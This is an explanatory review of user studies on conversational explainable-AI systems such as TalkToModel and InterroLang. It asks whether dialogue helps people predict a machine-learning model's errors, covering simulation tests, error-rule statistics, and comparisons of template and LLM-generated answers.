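# Can examples from a user's own dialogue reveal a model's failures? Evidence from evaluations of conversational explanation systems

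## What it means to predict a model's errors, and how studies test it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model learns a rule from past cases and applies it to new ones. A bank's model, for example, learns from old loans which applicants tended to repay, then recommends approving or declining the next applicant. The rule is often too complicated to read directly, so researchers build tools that explain it from the outside. One common tool, feature attribution, scores how much each part of an input (income, debts, length of credit history) contributed to a prediction. Such tools usually produce a fixed display. A conversational explanation system, also called "dialogue-based XAI", is software that answers a user's successive questions about a model,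 chosen from a menu or written in free text.

In a hypothetical example, a loan officer's model recommends declining an applicant. She asks why, and the system gives two reasons, a short credit history and high debts. She asks for similar past applicants and gets three, two of whom defaulted. She asks what would have changed the recommendation, and the answer is £4,000 less debt. She then raises the applicant's income by a fifth, and the recommendation stays the same. Finally, she asks where the model tends to go wrong, and the system lists twelve applicants the model misjudged, most of them self-employed.

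The officer now knows more about the model, but that doesn't mean she can tell when it is about to get the next application wrong. Researchers use the term "failure mode" for a recurring kind of input on which a model tends to be wrong, as opposed to a single mistake. Self-employment looks like a failure mode here, but twelve cases are weak evidence. Unless she also learns how many self-employed applicants the model judged correctly, she cannot tell whether the model does worse on them or whether many applicants are simply self-employed.

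### Which examples contain an error

After the first answer, the officer received only explanations by example, in which the system explains the model by showing cases. According to Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, software usually finds similar cases by searching the training data (the past cases from which the model learned) for the closest matches to the current case, generally among cases with the same label. A counterfactual example is a case altered just enough to change the model's prediction, as with the lower debt above. A what-if edit is a change the user makes to an input to see the model's new prediction. Some systems also list the model's mistakes. In some experiments, people guess first and then see the true answer, so their own guesses become the examples.

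A case reveals an error only if the person sees both the model's output and the true answer. Lists of the model's mistakes always show both. Guessing with feedback does too, if the feedback covers the model's answer as well as the person's.

Similar training cases come with a recorded outcome (this applicant defaulted), but the system may not show what the model predicts for them. Without those predictions, the officer learns about past applicants but not about the model's mistakes. The same-label search that Ma describes can also hide relevant cases. If the software looks for neighbours only among applicants who defaulted, it leaves out the near-identical applicant who repaid, whose case should make the officer doubt the recommendation.

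Counterfactual examples and what-if edits show only how the model behaves. An applicant with £4,000 less debt is hypothetical, so there is no actual repayment or default to compare with the prediction. The officer can still find a failure this way, but she has to rely on her own knowledge of lending to judge whether the prediction is right. If a higher income lowered the applicant's chances, she would recognise that something was wrong, whereas someone without that knowledge would just note that the model works that way.

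### Four things a study can measure

The most common test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output on a case without seeing that output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, trace the idea to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In the notation of *CoAX* (2026), the model turns an input $x$ into a prediction $\hat{y} = f(x)$, and the person produces an estimate $\check{y}$. The person does well when $\check{y} \approx \hat{y}$, whether or not the model's prediction is correct. *CoAX* argues that understanding what the AI predicts is a precondition for working well with it, so it makes sense to test that understanding before testing whether final decisions are correct. That is reasonable, but a person who can predict the AI's output may still not work well with it.

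Counterfactual simulation is a closely related task with two versions. Hase and Bansal gave people an input, the model's output and an explanation, and asked what the model would output for an edited version of the input. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people edit the input themselves, changing an attribute to get a different prediction. In an interview study, *Explanation Navigator* (2026) showed participants explanations of a model's score for one applicant, Alex, and asked a mix of such questions: whether a higher value on some feature would raise or lower Alex's score, what Alex could change to reach a score of 50, and what score a second applicant would get. Participants could answer all of these correctly without knowing whether the model's scores were accurate.

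In error prediction, a person says whether the model will be right or wrong on a particular case. The loan officer needs to do this, which means judging both what the model will predict and what the correct answer is. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) call this task "failure prediction" in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*.

In error identification, a person names the range or type of input where the model does badly. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about a deliberately weakened model. Participants chose from six options the range of a feature's values in which they believed the model made a substantial error. The researchers defined the correct range as the one where the weakened model differed most from a model with the full training data, so they judged answers against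 a better model rather than actual outcomes. Passing this test does not guarantee good error prediction, because a range where mistakes are frequent still contains many correct outputs, and someone who knows the range may have no way to tell them apart.

The fourth measure, reliance on advice, records whether people follow the model's recommendation. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong. Rong and colleagues also describe the opposite fault, a low rate of agreement with correct recommendations. People in these studies see the model's output before deciding, whereas forward simulation has to hide it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates the two designs on this basis. Reliance is weak evidence that people can predict a model's errors, because a doctor who overrules a wrong diagnosis may have recognised a case that the software handles badly, or may have known the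 correct one.

Forward simulation, error prediction and error identification all measure tested understanding, which people show by performing a task. Papers often call this "objective" understanding. Perceived understanding, which papers call "subjective", is how well people say they understand the model. Rong and colleagues warn that the two often disagree. Psychologists call one form of this disagreement the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) also distinguish "knowing that" from "knowing how". In their account, the two kinds of knowledge support each other, but having one does not prove that a person has the other. For example, a loan officer may be able to state that the model weighs debts heavily and still not know how to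 pick out the applications it will misjudge.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a model answers yes or no on 100 cases and gets 80 right. Two people who know the true answer to every case take a forward simulation test on all 100. With only two possible answers, anyone who predicts an output different from the true answer is predicting an error.

Person A always expects the model to be right, so they predict the true answer. Person B correctly predicts the model's output on 60 of the 80 cases the model gets right and 15 of the 20 it gets wrong.

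| Invented figures | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs predicted correctly, all 100 cases | 80 | 75 |
| On the 80 cases where the model is right | 80 | 60 |
| On the 20 cases where the model is wrong (errors foreseen) | 0 | 15 |
| False alarms (errors expected where the model is right) | 0 | 20 |

A has the higher simulation accuracy, 80% against 75%, but predicted none of the model's errors. A may know nothing about the model.

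In general, if the model is right on a share $a$ of the cases, and a person correctly predicts its output on a share $r$ of those cases and a share $w$ of the rest, then simulation accuracy is $ar + (1-a)w$. When the model is usually right, $w$ has little effect on the total. At $a = 0.8$, going from predicting none of the model's errors to predicting all of them adds 20 points, as much as a person loses if $r$ falls from 100% to 75%.

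A single accuracy percentage can hide whether people recognize a model's errors, even when a study asks them directly whether the model will be right. Suppose person A answers "right" every time and scores 80% without identifying any errors. Person B scores 75% and expects an error on 35 cases, of which the model gets 15 wrong and 20 right. Reporting accuracy separately for the cases the model got right and the cases it got wrong shows both that B recognizes errors A misses and that B doubts many correct answers. Whether a bank would rather have A or B check its loans depends on what a second look costs compared with a missed mistake, which accuracy scores don't measure.

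The example is artificial in that people who know every true answer do not need a model. When people do not know the true answers, their guesses about the model's output do not show which cases they expect it to get wrong. The same problem arises in tasks with more than two possible answers, where a person may correctly expect a mistake but predict the wrong incorrect answer. In both situations, researchers have to ask people directly whether they expect the model to be wrong.

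### How the design of a test changes its meaning

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment around problems of this kind. The participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward simulation test, each participant studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions but no explanations, and then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. The participant then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the prediction test on the same new inputs.

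Testing people before and after they see explanations gives each person a baseline. The explanation is added between the two rounds, so a gain should come from it. But by the second round participants have also seen the learning examples twice and the test inputs once, and practice alone could raise their scores a little. A separate control group guards against that. Rong and colleagues found that slightly more than 55% of the user studies in their survey put each person in only one condition, about 30% put everyone through all conditions, and about 15% mixed the two. They urge researchers to include a group without explanations, because if a study only compares explanation methods with each other, one will always score best, even if none of them helps.

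Comparing a dialogue with no explanation at all would be too easy a test, so studies usually compare it with an explanation dashboard, a point-and-click display of the same kinds of explanation. This comparison shows what the conversation itself adds. Kruschel and colleagues instead gave both of their groups the same dashboard. One group could also question an assistant that ran on a large language model, while the other had a fixed page of questions and answers. A difference between these groups would be due to the conversation. The study therefore can't measure whether the dashboard itself helped, because every participant had it.

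Studies also differ in whether explanations stay on the screen during the test. Hase and Bansal removed them because one of the methods they tried, LIME, shows the model's predicted output alongside a simple formula that approximates the model around a single case, so anyone who can see the display can copy the answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* instead leaves the explanation visible over 20 test trials and hides only the AI's decision. That measures how well people read an explanation, while Hase and Bansal measured what people had retained. Because people forget, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternates training and test cases so that less depends on memory. With a conversational system, removing the dialogue at test time is stricter than daily use, since a real loan officer could keep asking questions. But it does separate people who have learned something about the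 model from people who have learned to query the software.

Test cases also have to be new. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies had people predict outputs on the same data points that the explanations covered. *InterroLang* (2023), which tests forward simulation inside a dialogue system, uses cases the participant has not seen before, but the participant sees an explanation of each case and can request more before guessing the model's output. That output may be a wrong classification, so the test includes the model's mistakes along with its correct outputs.

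The remaining issue is the share of errors in the sample. Hase and Bansal balanced their data by whether the model was correct, so that nobody could succeed by guessing the true label. In the invented example, a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs drops Person A to 50% and leaves Person B at 75%, which reverses their ranking. Kruschel and colleagues similarly used eight cases that the model predicted well and eight that it predicted badly in their learning phase. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* instead uses a task in which domain knowledge and visual intuition do not help. Because participants do not know the true answer, they cannot rely on it to predict the model's output, but the task also cannot test whether they would recognise an error.

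Balancing has a drawback that papers seldom explain. If Person B is given 40 right and 40 wrong outputs and predicts 30 of the errors with 10 false alarms, three-quarters of B's warnings are correct. On the original 100 cases, fewer than half were correct. A model in use is wrong far less often than a balanced sample suggests, so people who learn from such a sample may expect too many errors.

Under these stricter conditions, few explanations helped. Across both kinds of simulation, LIME raised accuracy by about 11 points on the personal records but had almost no effect on the film reviews. The method closest to explanation by example, which shows the most similar of a set of representative cases, raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points from a baseline of 63%. In forward simulation, it was 2.6 points below the baseline, well within the margin of error. The samples were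 small (39 user tests across ten conditions, some of which ended early), so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### How often researchers run these tests

Papers on explainability rarely include an evaluation with people, though estimates of how many do vary widely. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability in a large database of publications. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that pointed to an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that had introduced an explanation method at major conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 22% included a user study, a share some thirty times higher.

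Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Suh and colleagues' search misses any paper that reports a user study but doesn't mention it in the abstract, whereas Nauta and colleagues reviewed the main text of each paper and drew their sample from selective venues. The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound, though Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would only bring it to 7%. They also note that many of the 128 evaluations did little more than ask people whether they found the method explainable, which measures perceived understanding at best.

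Few user studies test whether people can predict a model's errors. Rong and colleagues surveyed 97 papers with user studies from five years of leading conferences. Based on their tables, 25 papers tested understanding and 22 asked about perceived understanding, with nine doing both. Seven observed whether people followed the model's advice. Nineteen used forward simulation, and only one tested failure prediction, a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues of a model that answers questions about pictures.

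That last count is too strict. Elsewhere in the survey, Rong and colleagues mention one study of failure prediction with images and two in which people judged whether an AI was correct. They also classify under forward simulation a paper whose title is about guessing incorrectly predicted labels. In three other studies, people had to detect wrong decisions, and success rates ranged from low to high. Including all of these, the total is still fewer than ten of the 97 papers.

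Common measures may not substitute for the rarer measure of how well people predict a model's errors. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a review of 73 papers that treats trust, understanding, usefulness and performance as related outcomes that cannot replace one another. Even less research covers dialogue. Kruschel and colleagues (2026) knew of no earlier work that had directly examined whether conversational help from a large language model makes people better at finding a model's errors.

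## TalkToModel and InterroLang: systems that can be asked about a model's mistakes

TalkToModel is a conversational explanation system that can answer the loan officer's last question, about where the model tends to go wrong. Its answer includes the correct outputs as well as the mistakes. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, a text chat about models that classify rows of a table, such as patients or loan applicants. In one published conversation about a diabetes model, a user asks for the predictions on patients older than 30, then how those predictions would change if everyone's body mass index (BMI) rose by 10, how much BMI matters in this group, and finally which types of patients the model typically gets wrong.

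### From a question to a query

A language model first translates each message into a formal query, a short command in a language that Slack and colleagues designed. A question about the three most important features for people older than thirty-five becomes `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`, where the filter selects the people and `topk 3` returns the features. Other commands change a feature's value, generate counterfactual examples, list the wrong predictions or compute the model's accuracy. Another command retrieves the last filter in the conversation, so when the user asks which patients the model gets wrong "here", the query can reuse the age limit from earlier messages.

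The translator is T5, an existing language model that Slack and colleagues trained further on artificial pairs of questions and queries. They wrote 687 question templates with blanks for details such as feature names and numbers. The software fills these in from the dataset in use, typically producing 20,000 to 40,000 pairs. T5 could still write a nonexistent command, so at each step the system sets the probability of any ungrammatical continuation to zero. Every query is then grammatical, but may not match what the user meant.

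To test how well T5 translated questions into queries, the researchers wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets, paid crowd workers to rephrase them, and counted how often T5's query exactly matched the correct one. The largest version of T5 scored 76.8% on the diabetes data, 66.4% on data about reoffending and 63.5% on German credit data. When the correct query had a structure missing from the training pairs, accuracy fell to between 24% and 51%. A wrong translation is hard to notice because the user gets accurate figures that answer a different question. The reply restates the filter ("age greater than 30"), so an attentive user might catch some of these errors.

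Next, the software runs the query on the model and the data. For feature attribution it tries several methods and keeps the one that best fits the model's behaviour. It adds small random changes to the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

$$\text{Fudge}(f, x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m) \right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's predicted probability for case $x$, $m$ marks the features to disturb, and $\epsilon_n$ is one of $N = 10{,}000$ random draws. The software computes this score for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half of all features, and sums the scores. A high total means that disturbing the features ranked as most important does change the prediction.

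Finally, the software inserts the results into a prewritten template for that command. No language model generates any part of the reply, so the reply can't contain figures made up by one.

### What the "mistakes" answer establishes

To answer the question about errors, the software trains a second, much simpler model on the patients in the group to separate those the diabetes model got wrong from those it got right. This model is a shallow decision tree, which sorts patients by a few yes-or-no splits, such as whether BMI is above 26.95. The reply lists the branches where errors are common, and for patients over 30 it listed three. The last column gives exact 95% binomial intervals, which are not in the paper but were calculated from its reported counts.

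| Patients over 30 with | Model wrong on | Reported error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI above 26.95, glucose up to 125, family-history score up to 0.943 | 33 of 53 | 62.3% | 48% to 75% |
| BMI above 26.95, glucose above 125, age above 57.5 | 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 24% to 91% |
| BMI up to 26.95, glucose above 180.5 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% to 100% |

The rule with a 100% error rate looks the most alarming but has the least evidence, only two patients. If the model were wrong on a share $p$ of all such patients, it would be wrong on both with probability $p^2$, which drops to 2.5% only when $p$ is about 0.16. The two errors are therefore compatible with a model that gets five out of six such patients right. The rule about older patients with high glucose is not much better supported, since the model's true error rate on them could be anywhere from a quarter to nine-tenths.

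Even these intervals make the rules look more reliable than they are. They are valid only if somebody chose the groups before looking at the errors, but the tree searched for cut-offs that group errors together. With enough possible cut-offs, some small group will consist mostly of errors by chance. Researchers usually guard against this by fitting the tree on some patients and counting the errors on others, but Slack and colleagues describe no such check. Their supplement shows the "mistakes" command running on test data, which the diabetes model did not train on, but the tree that produced the rules was fitted to those same cases.

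The 53-patient rule has the most evidence, and the model's 62.3% error rate in this group is surprisingly high. The model chooses between two answers, so if that rate is accurate, a doctor would do better by reversing every prediction for these patients. But the interval includes 50%, at which reversing gains nothing. Settling whether the group is a real failure mode would require new patients.

A doctor who used all three rules to predict errors on the same data would expect errors for 63 patients and be right for 40 of them and wrong for 23. She could not tell how many errors she would miss, because the reply does not include the number that fall outside the rules. The reply also omits whether the model wrongly predicted diabetes or wrongly ruled it out, and the overall error rate for patients over 30, though she could get that rate by asking another question.

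Still, the rules come with a count of correct predictions, which the loan officer's list of mistakes lacked. The doctor can see that the model judged 20 of the 53 patients correctly. In the same conversation, TalkToModel gives BMI's average importance rank as 2.86, with a 95% interval from 2.685 to 3.035. Oddly, it gives no such interval for the error rates, only sample sizes, and a reader without statistical training may not see how little "100% of 2" means.

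### The comparison with a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source explanation dashboard. They recruited 13 machine-learning professionals and 45 healthcare workers, 43 of whom had no experience of machine learning or had only read about it online. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each interface after a tutorial on that interface. The researchers randomized the order of the interfaces and the questions.

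| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Professionals, dashboard | Professionals, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those completed | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions (calculated) | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

Participants could choose "Could not determine", and the published accuracy figures leave those questions out. This could inflate the accuracy of an interface on which people skipped the hard questions. People skipped more questions with the dashboard, so TalkToModel's lead in accuracy is larger when skipped questions count as failures. Participants were also faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76.3 seconds per question, compared with 158.8 with the dashboard.

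Most participants also preferred TalkToModel. Among healthcare workers, 82.2% found it easier than the dashboard, 84.4% found it faster, 77.7% were more confident in their answers and 73.3% said they would be more likely to use it. The machine learning professionals gave similar ratings for ease and speed (84.6% each), but only 69.2% were more confident and 53.8% (seven of 13) were more likely to use it. One said they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds. After each question, the professionals rated their confidence about the same with both interfaces, even though all their answers were right with TalkToModel and more than a third were wrong with the dashboard.

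These differences are large, but they concern how well people find information. Participants could use the interface throughout, and both interfaces could answer every question. Each block of questions covered the top three features in a subgroup, the rank of one feature for one patient, a count of one kind of error, the predicted probability after a what-if edit, and which of two features mattered more for one patient. Someone could get full marks by typing in each question and copying the reply, without learning anything about the model.

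The pattern of mistakes fits this reading. Two questions about the most important features for individual predictions produced 47.4% of the healthcare workers' mistakes and 44.4% of the professionals'. Answering them on the dashboard meant opening the right tab, selecting the right patient and then ranking the features, while in the chat it took one sentence. The system also failed to resolve only six of participants' more than 1,000 messages. That is fewer failures than the 76.8% parsing score would suggest, but exact matching is a strict standard, and participants could reuse the wording of the study's questions.

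The only question about errors was how many there were, for example how many people the model wrongly predicted to have diabetes. Participants did not have to request the "mistakes" rules or apply them to new patients, so the study did not test error prediction. It does support the more basic claim that people with no training in machine learning can get facts about a model from a dialogue that they often fail to get from a dashboard.

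### InterroLang and models that read text

*TalkToModel*, by Slack, Krishna and colleagues, supports only tabular data, according to the project's code page. It can discuss a model trained on loan records but not one that judges the sentiment of a text. *InterroLang* extends the design to text and lets users question three models. The first answers yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages and is right 72.11% of the time. The second labels tweets as offensive or not, with 81.42% accuracy. The third labels what a speaker is doing in a conversation, such as asking or instructing, and has an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 68.7%.

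Predictions about text need different kinds of explanation than predictions about patient records. InterroLang can score individual words or sentences by their influence on the output, retrieve the training texts closest in meaning to the input, and rewrite an input to produce a counterfactual example. It can also generate adversarial examples, which are inputs with small edits meant to cause a wrong answer, and altered copies that should keep the same label. A language model writes free-text rationales that justify the output.

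InterroLang's "mistakes" command does less than TalkToModel's. It counts the errors and can list them, but it does not produce rules that describe them, perhaps because text has no columns like BMI or glucose on which a shallow decision tree could split. For the question-answering model, it reports 912 errors in 3,270 cases and prints the identification numbers of those 912. The user can open any of them but has to look for patterns without the system's help.

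A sample dialogue in the appendix shows how hard that can be. The user opens case 42 from the list of errors, a question about whether an interstate goes coast to coast. The accompanying passage is about US Route 20, a coast-to-coast road that belongs to a different highway system. The adversarial example replaces "goes" with "die", and the model's answer changes from "true" (99.0% confidence) to "false" (99.7%). The counterfactual example changes "US 20" to "US 2000" and makes several other meaningless changes. The adversarial example gives the model's original answer as "true", but the counterfactual example gives it as "false" for the same passage, so a user trying to understand the model would have to decide which explanation to believe.

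Ten computational linguistics and computer science students, who worked as research assistants at the researchers' institute, tried the system and rated each reply positive or negative. The table shows some of their ratings next to the results of the simulation test, which a smaller group took.

| Type of reply | Rated correct | Rated helpful | Model's output guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
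| Mistakes summary | 81.25% | 68.75% | not tested |
| Free-text rationale | 62.07% | 62.50% | 94.74% |
| Word-level feature attribution | 55.88% | 42.25% | 91.43% |
| Similar examples | 53.57% | 45.61% | 88.46% |
| Counterfactual example | 40.00% | 27.03% | 85.00% |
| Adversarial example | 61.90% | 40.00% | 84.00% |

The mistakes summary did well on every rating, and *InterroLang* concludes that this operation is essential to understanding a model. The ratings are too weak to support that conclusion, because "correct" means that a student judged the reply to be correct, and a count of errors is easy to read and gives little reason for doubt. The low marks for counterfactual examples probably reflect the text generator more than counterfactuals in general, since it often failed to find any edit that changed the model's output.

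### Did the dialogue beat single explanations?

*InterroLang* claims in its abstract that users predicted the model's output more reliably from a dialogue than from one-off explanations. The evidence is a forward simulation test with six participants. Four were authors of the paper, and the other two came from the group of ten students.

Each participant received nine random cases, three per model, for a total of 54 across all participants. For each case, they shuffled a list of six explanation types and requested the first. They could then guess the model's output or request the next explanation. If the system misinterpreted a request, they had to ignore the reply and try again, so the results cover only requests the system understood. After guessing, they rated each explanation they had used as helpful or unhelpful.

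The paper measures accuracy in two ways. For each type of explanation, overall accuracy is the share of uses in which the participant's final guess matched the model's output. The second measure counts only the uses that the participant rated helpful. Both measures credit a correct final guess to every explanation they count. If a participant looked at similar examples, then a counterfactual, then a rationale, and guessed correctly, all three types are scored as successes, even if the participant relied only on the rationale.

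Participants used almost four explanations per guess on average, so the scores in the table overlap heavily and don't support a ranking. The counts are also small. The smallest that fit the published percentages are 18 correct out of 19 for rationales, 23 of 26 for similar examples, 17 of 20 for counterfactuals and 21 of 25 for adversarial examples. At those counts, the 95% interval runs from 74% to almost 100% for rationales and from 62% to 97% for counterfactuals. These two intervals would still overlap if the counts were doubled, which would also fit the published percentages.

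Participants chose when to stop and guess. None were required to guess after exactly one explanation, or without any. *InterroLang* reports very few cases in which a single explanation was enough, but this reflects when participants felt ready to guess, and they presumably kept going longest on the hard cases. The claim in the abstract is therefore plausible, but the experiment did not test it. To show that dialogue helps, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign some cases to a guess after one explanation and others to a guess after several.

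A group without explanations would also have provided a baseline. If we treat the conversation model's F1 score as a rough accuracy, the three models are right on about 74% of cases. A participant who always predicted the true answer, like Person A in the earlier example, would therefore score about 74% without any explanation.

The published scores are higher than that. If the sample contained a typical share of errors, even a participant who predicted every correct output would need to predict about six in ten of the wrong ones to reach 90%. But the explanations gave the output away, so the scores are not good evidence that people can foresee a model's mistakes. The language model that writes a rationale receives the explained model's classification and justifies it, so a rationale that points to several insults reveals that the tweet was labelled offensive. In the sample dialogue, the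 counterfactual and adversarial replies also print the original output, and the test instructions do not mention hiding those lines.

A breakdown by right and wrong outputs would have helped resolve this, but neither the main results nor the appendix contains one. The test also left out the mistakes summary, the only operation that deals with errors directly and one of those the students rated best. *InterroLang* notes that explanations sometimes created false trust. When participants rated a counterfactual helpful, they guessed correctly 80% of the time, compared with 85% for counterfactuals overall. This comparison may rest on as few as five occasions, so it shows only that cases of false trust occurred.

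### Templates and generated answers

Templates keep the figures intact but read stiffly, and a large language model could write more natural replies. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, using 20 exchanges from real conversations in which a system had answered questions about a loan model and a diabetes model from templates. One of OpenAI's GPT models (GPT-4.1 in one part of the paper, GPT-4o in another) wrote an alternative answer to each question. Its prompt contained the prediction, the original explanation, the user's question and an instruction to add nothing new. Nine experts and eleven laypeople rated both versions from 1 to 5, but technical faults meant that only seven people completed all 20.

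Both groups rated the generated answers more useful than the templates, with the average rising from 2.9 to 4.2 among experts and from 2.5 to 3.9 among laypeople. Experts rated the generated answers less factually correct, at 3.8 compared with 4.5 for the templates. Laypeople gave the generated answers 3.8 and the templates 3.6 for correctness, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts' correctness ratings fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 for answers based on similar cases, but from 4.5 to 3.7 for counterfactual examples.

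Feature attribution had the worst results, with the experts' average dropping from 4.55 to 2.35. The original system had flipped the axis of its bar charts to make them easier for laypeople, and the language model sometimes read the bars the usual way despite instructions. Laypeople still preferred the language model's versions.

The correctness ratings are less reliable than these averages suggest. Feustel and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, from the three raters in each group who agreed most. It was 0.018 for the experts and 0.036 for the laypeople. So even the experts had no shared view of which answers were accurate, and the paper gives no separate count of factual errors to check the ratings against. The statistical tests also treat ratings as independent, although each person gave many.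 There is better support for the finding that fluent answers seem more useful, including some that get the explanation wrong.

This matters for questions about mistakes because a small detail, such as the number of samples, can determine how far to trust an answer. TalkToModel's template always gives that number, as in "of 8 samples". A generated version might say only that the model struggles with older patients who have high glucose, which sounds more helpful but leaves out how few samples support it. Whether language models do this is an open question, since none of the four explanation types in the study dealt with the model's errors.

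### Later systems

More recent systems tend to use a large language model to interpret the question but not to calculate the answer. *Explanation Navigator* starts from such a design, in which the language model picks from a fixed set of explanation operations and ordinary code runs them. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to a model that forecasts a building's electricity use. Its language model is given a description of 20 available functions and chooses which to call and with what values, so the system doesn't need a special query language or thousands of artificial training questions.

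A newer study reports 94% accuracy in interpreting questions and compares it with TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the two figures come from different tests. TalkToModel's is for diabetes questions that crowd workers rephrased. The newer figure is for 100 questions about energy data, 80 of which a language model generated from 20 handwritten examples and the researchers then checked. It is also the best result among four language models, two of which scored between 74% and 79%. Better language models have probably made interpretation more reliable, but these numbers don't show by how much.

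Krjutškov and colleagues also had three energy specialists answer five questions with a dashboard and five with the assistant. The specialists got 93% right with the dashboard and 100% with the assistant, a difference of one answer out of 15. They all used the dashboard first, so practice may explain the improvement. In one task, they had to identify a case where the model makes an error, which is closer to this report's subject than anything in the TalkToModel study. But because they could use the system while answering, they could find a past error by comparing predictions with recorded values, without any idea of where the model would err next.

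Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, later connected the same system to a model that predicts heart disease and gave it a function for finding misclassified patients. Here the language model never receives the results. It writes a sentence about what it is going to do, and the software then displays the output through fixed templates. This is mainly to keep patient data away from outside companies, but it also means that, as in TalkToModel, the language model cannot distort a figure.

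Five people with healthcare backgrounds used both this assistant and a dashboard with the same model and explanation methods, and neither was clearly better. They found the assistant easier to start with and better at keeping to one patient, while the dashboard let them see individual and overall information together. All three who gave interviews wanted a combination. The study had little scope to examine failure modes, because the heart disease model was right on about 80% of its 60 test patients, which leaves roughly 12 mistakes. Sorting those into types would soon produce groups of only two or three patients, as with the TalkToModel rule that was wrong on "100% of 2".

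## A before-and-after test of dialogue against a written report

People in the TalkToModel study could keep the system open while they answered questions, so their scores measure how well they looked things up. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, tested what people still know about a model once they can no longer use the system. They recruited 200 people online to learn about a model that classifies people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. One group clicked on questions in a menu, while the other read a written report that contained all the answers. Both groups then predicted the model's outputs without help, and the group with the menu did better.

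### Three rounds of predictions

The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on the same collection of personal records that Hase and Bansal had used, with attributes such as age, occupation and investment outcome. Each participant went through four steps:

1. They saw ten people from the records and guessed each one's income group from general knowledge, knowing nothing about the model.
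2. In each of ten learning rounds, they guessed again for a new person, then saw the model's prediction and the explanations. Next they predicted the model's output for an altered version of that person, with the changes highlighted.
3. They rated their own understanding and found out how many of the altered cases they had got right.
4. They saw the original ten people again and predicted how the model would classify them, with no explanations on the screen.

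The menu offered seven questions, and the written report answered the same seven in the same order.

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which attributes had the biggest impact on this prediction? | LIME | The three most important attributes |
| Which had the smallest impact? | LIME | The least important attribute |
| How strong was each attribute? | LIME | A plot of all the contributions |
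| What would have to be different to switch the prediction? | DiCE | Counterfactual examples, such as the same person in another occupation |
| How much could change without affecting the prediction? | Anchors | A set of conditions that keep the prediction the same |
| What happens if one attribute changes and the rest stay the same? | Ceteris paribus | The values of that attribute that would switch the prediction |
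| How are the values of an attribute distributed? | Summary statistics | For example, ages from 17 to 90 with a mean of about 38 |

Only the counterfactual examples and the single-feature changes explained the model by showing cases, and all of these were hypothetical. A single-feature change is like a what-if edit, except that the software chooses the values to try. The menu had no list of the model's mistakes and no similar past cases, and the procedure had no step in which participants learned what anyone really earned, so they had no direct way to find out where the model was wrong.

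The dialogue was also limited, in that participants couldn't type their own questions. The researchers wanted to rule out misunderstandings and avoid preparing the training phrases that a parser like TalkToModel's needs. The experiment therefore compares choosing what to read with getting everything at once. Mindlin and Cimiano (2025), in *Dialogue-Based XAI Approaches*, later addressed the range of designs between a static report and free-form chat.

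### Adjusting scores for difficulty

Some of the ten test cases were presumably easier than others. Almost anyone might guess the output for a senior manager with large investment gains, while a self-employed craftsman of 50 could go either way. To allow for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a difficulty for every case and an ability for every person from the same grid of right and wrong answers. In the one-parameter version that they chose, the chance that a person with ability $\theta$ gets a case of difficulty $b$ right is

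$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty of the case has a 50% chance, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The software looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid.

This correction changes little. In the one-parameter version, two people who each get seven of the same ten cases right receive the same ability score, even if one got the harder seven. As long as everyone answered the same ten cases, which the design implies, the adjusted scores rank participants in the same order as a simple count of correct answers. The significance test uses only that order, so the adjustment can hardly have created the difference between the groups. It did add a little random variation, so the researchers averaged over 100 runs.

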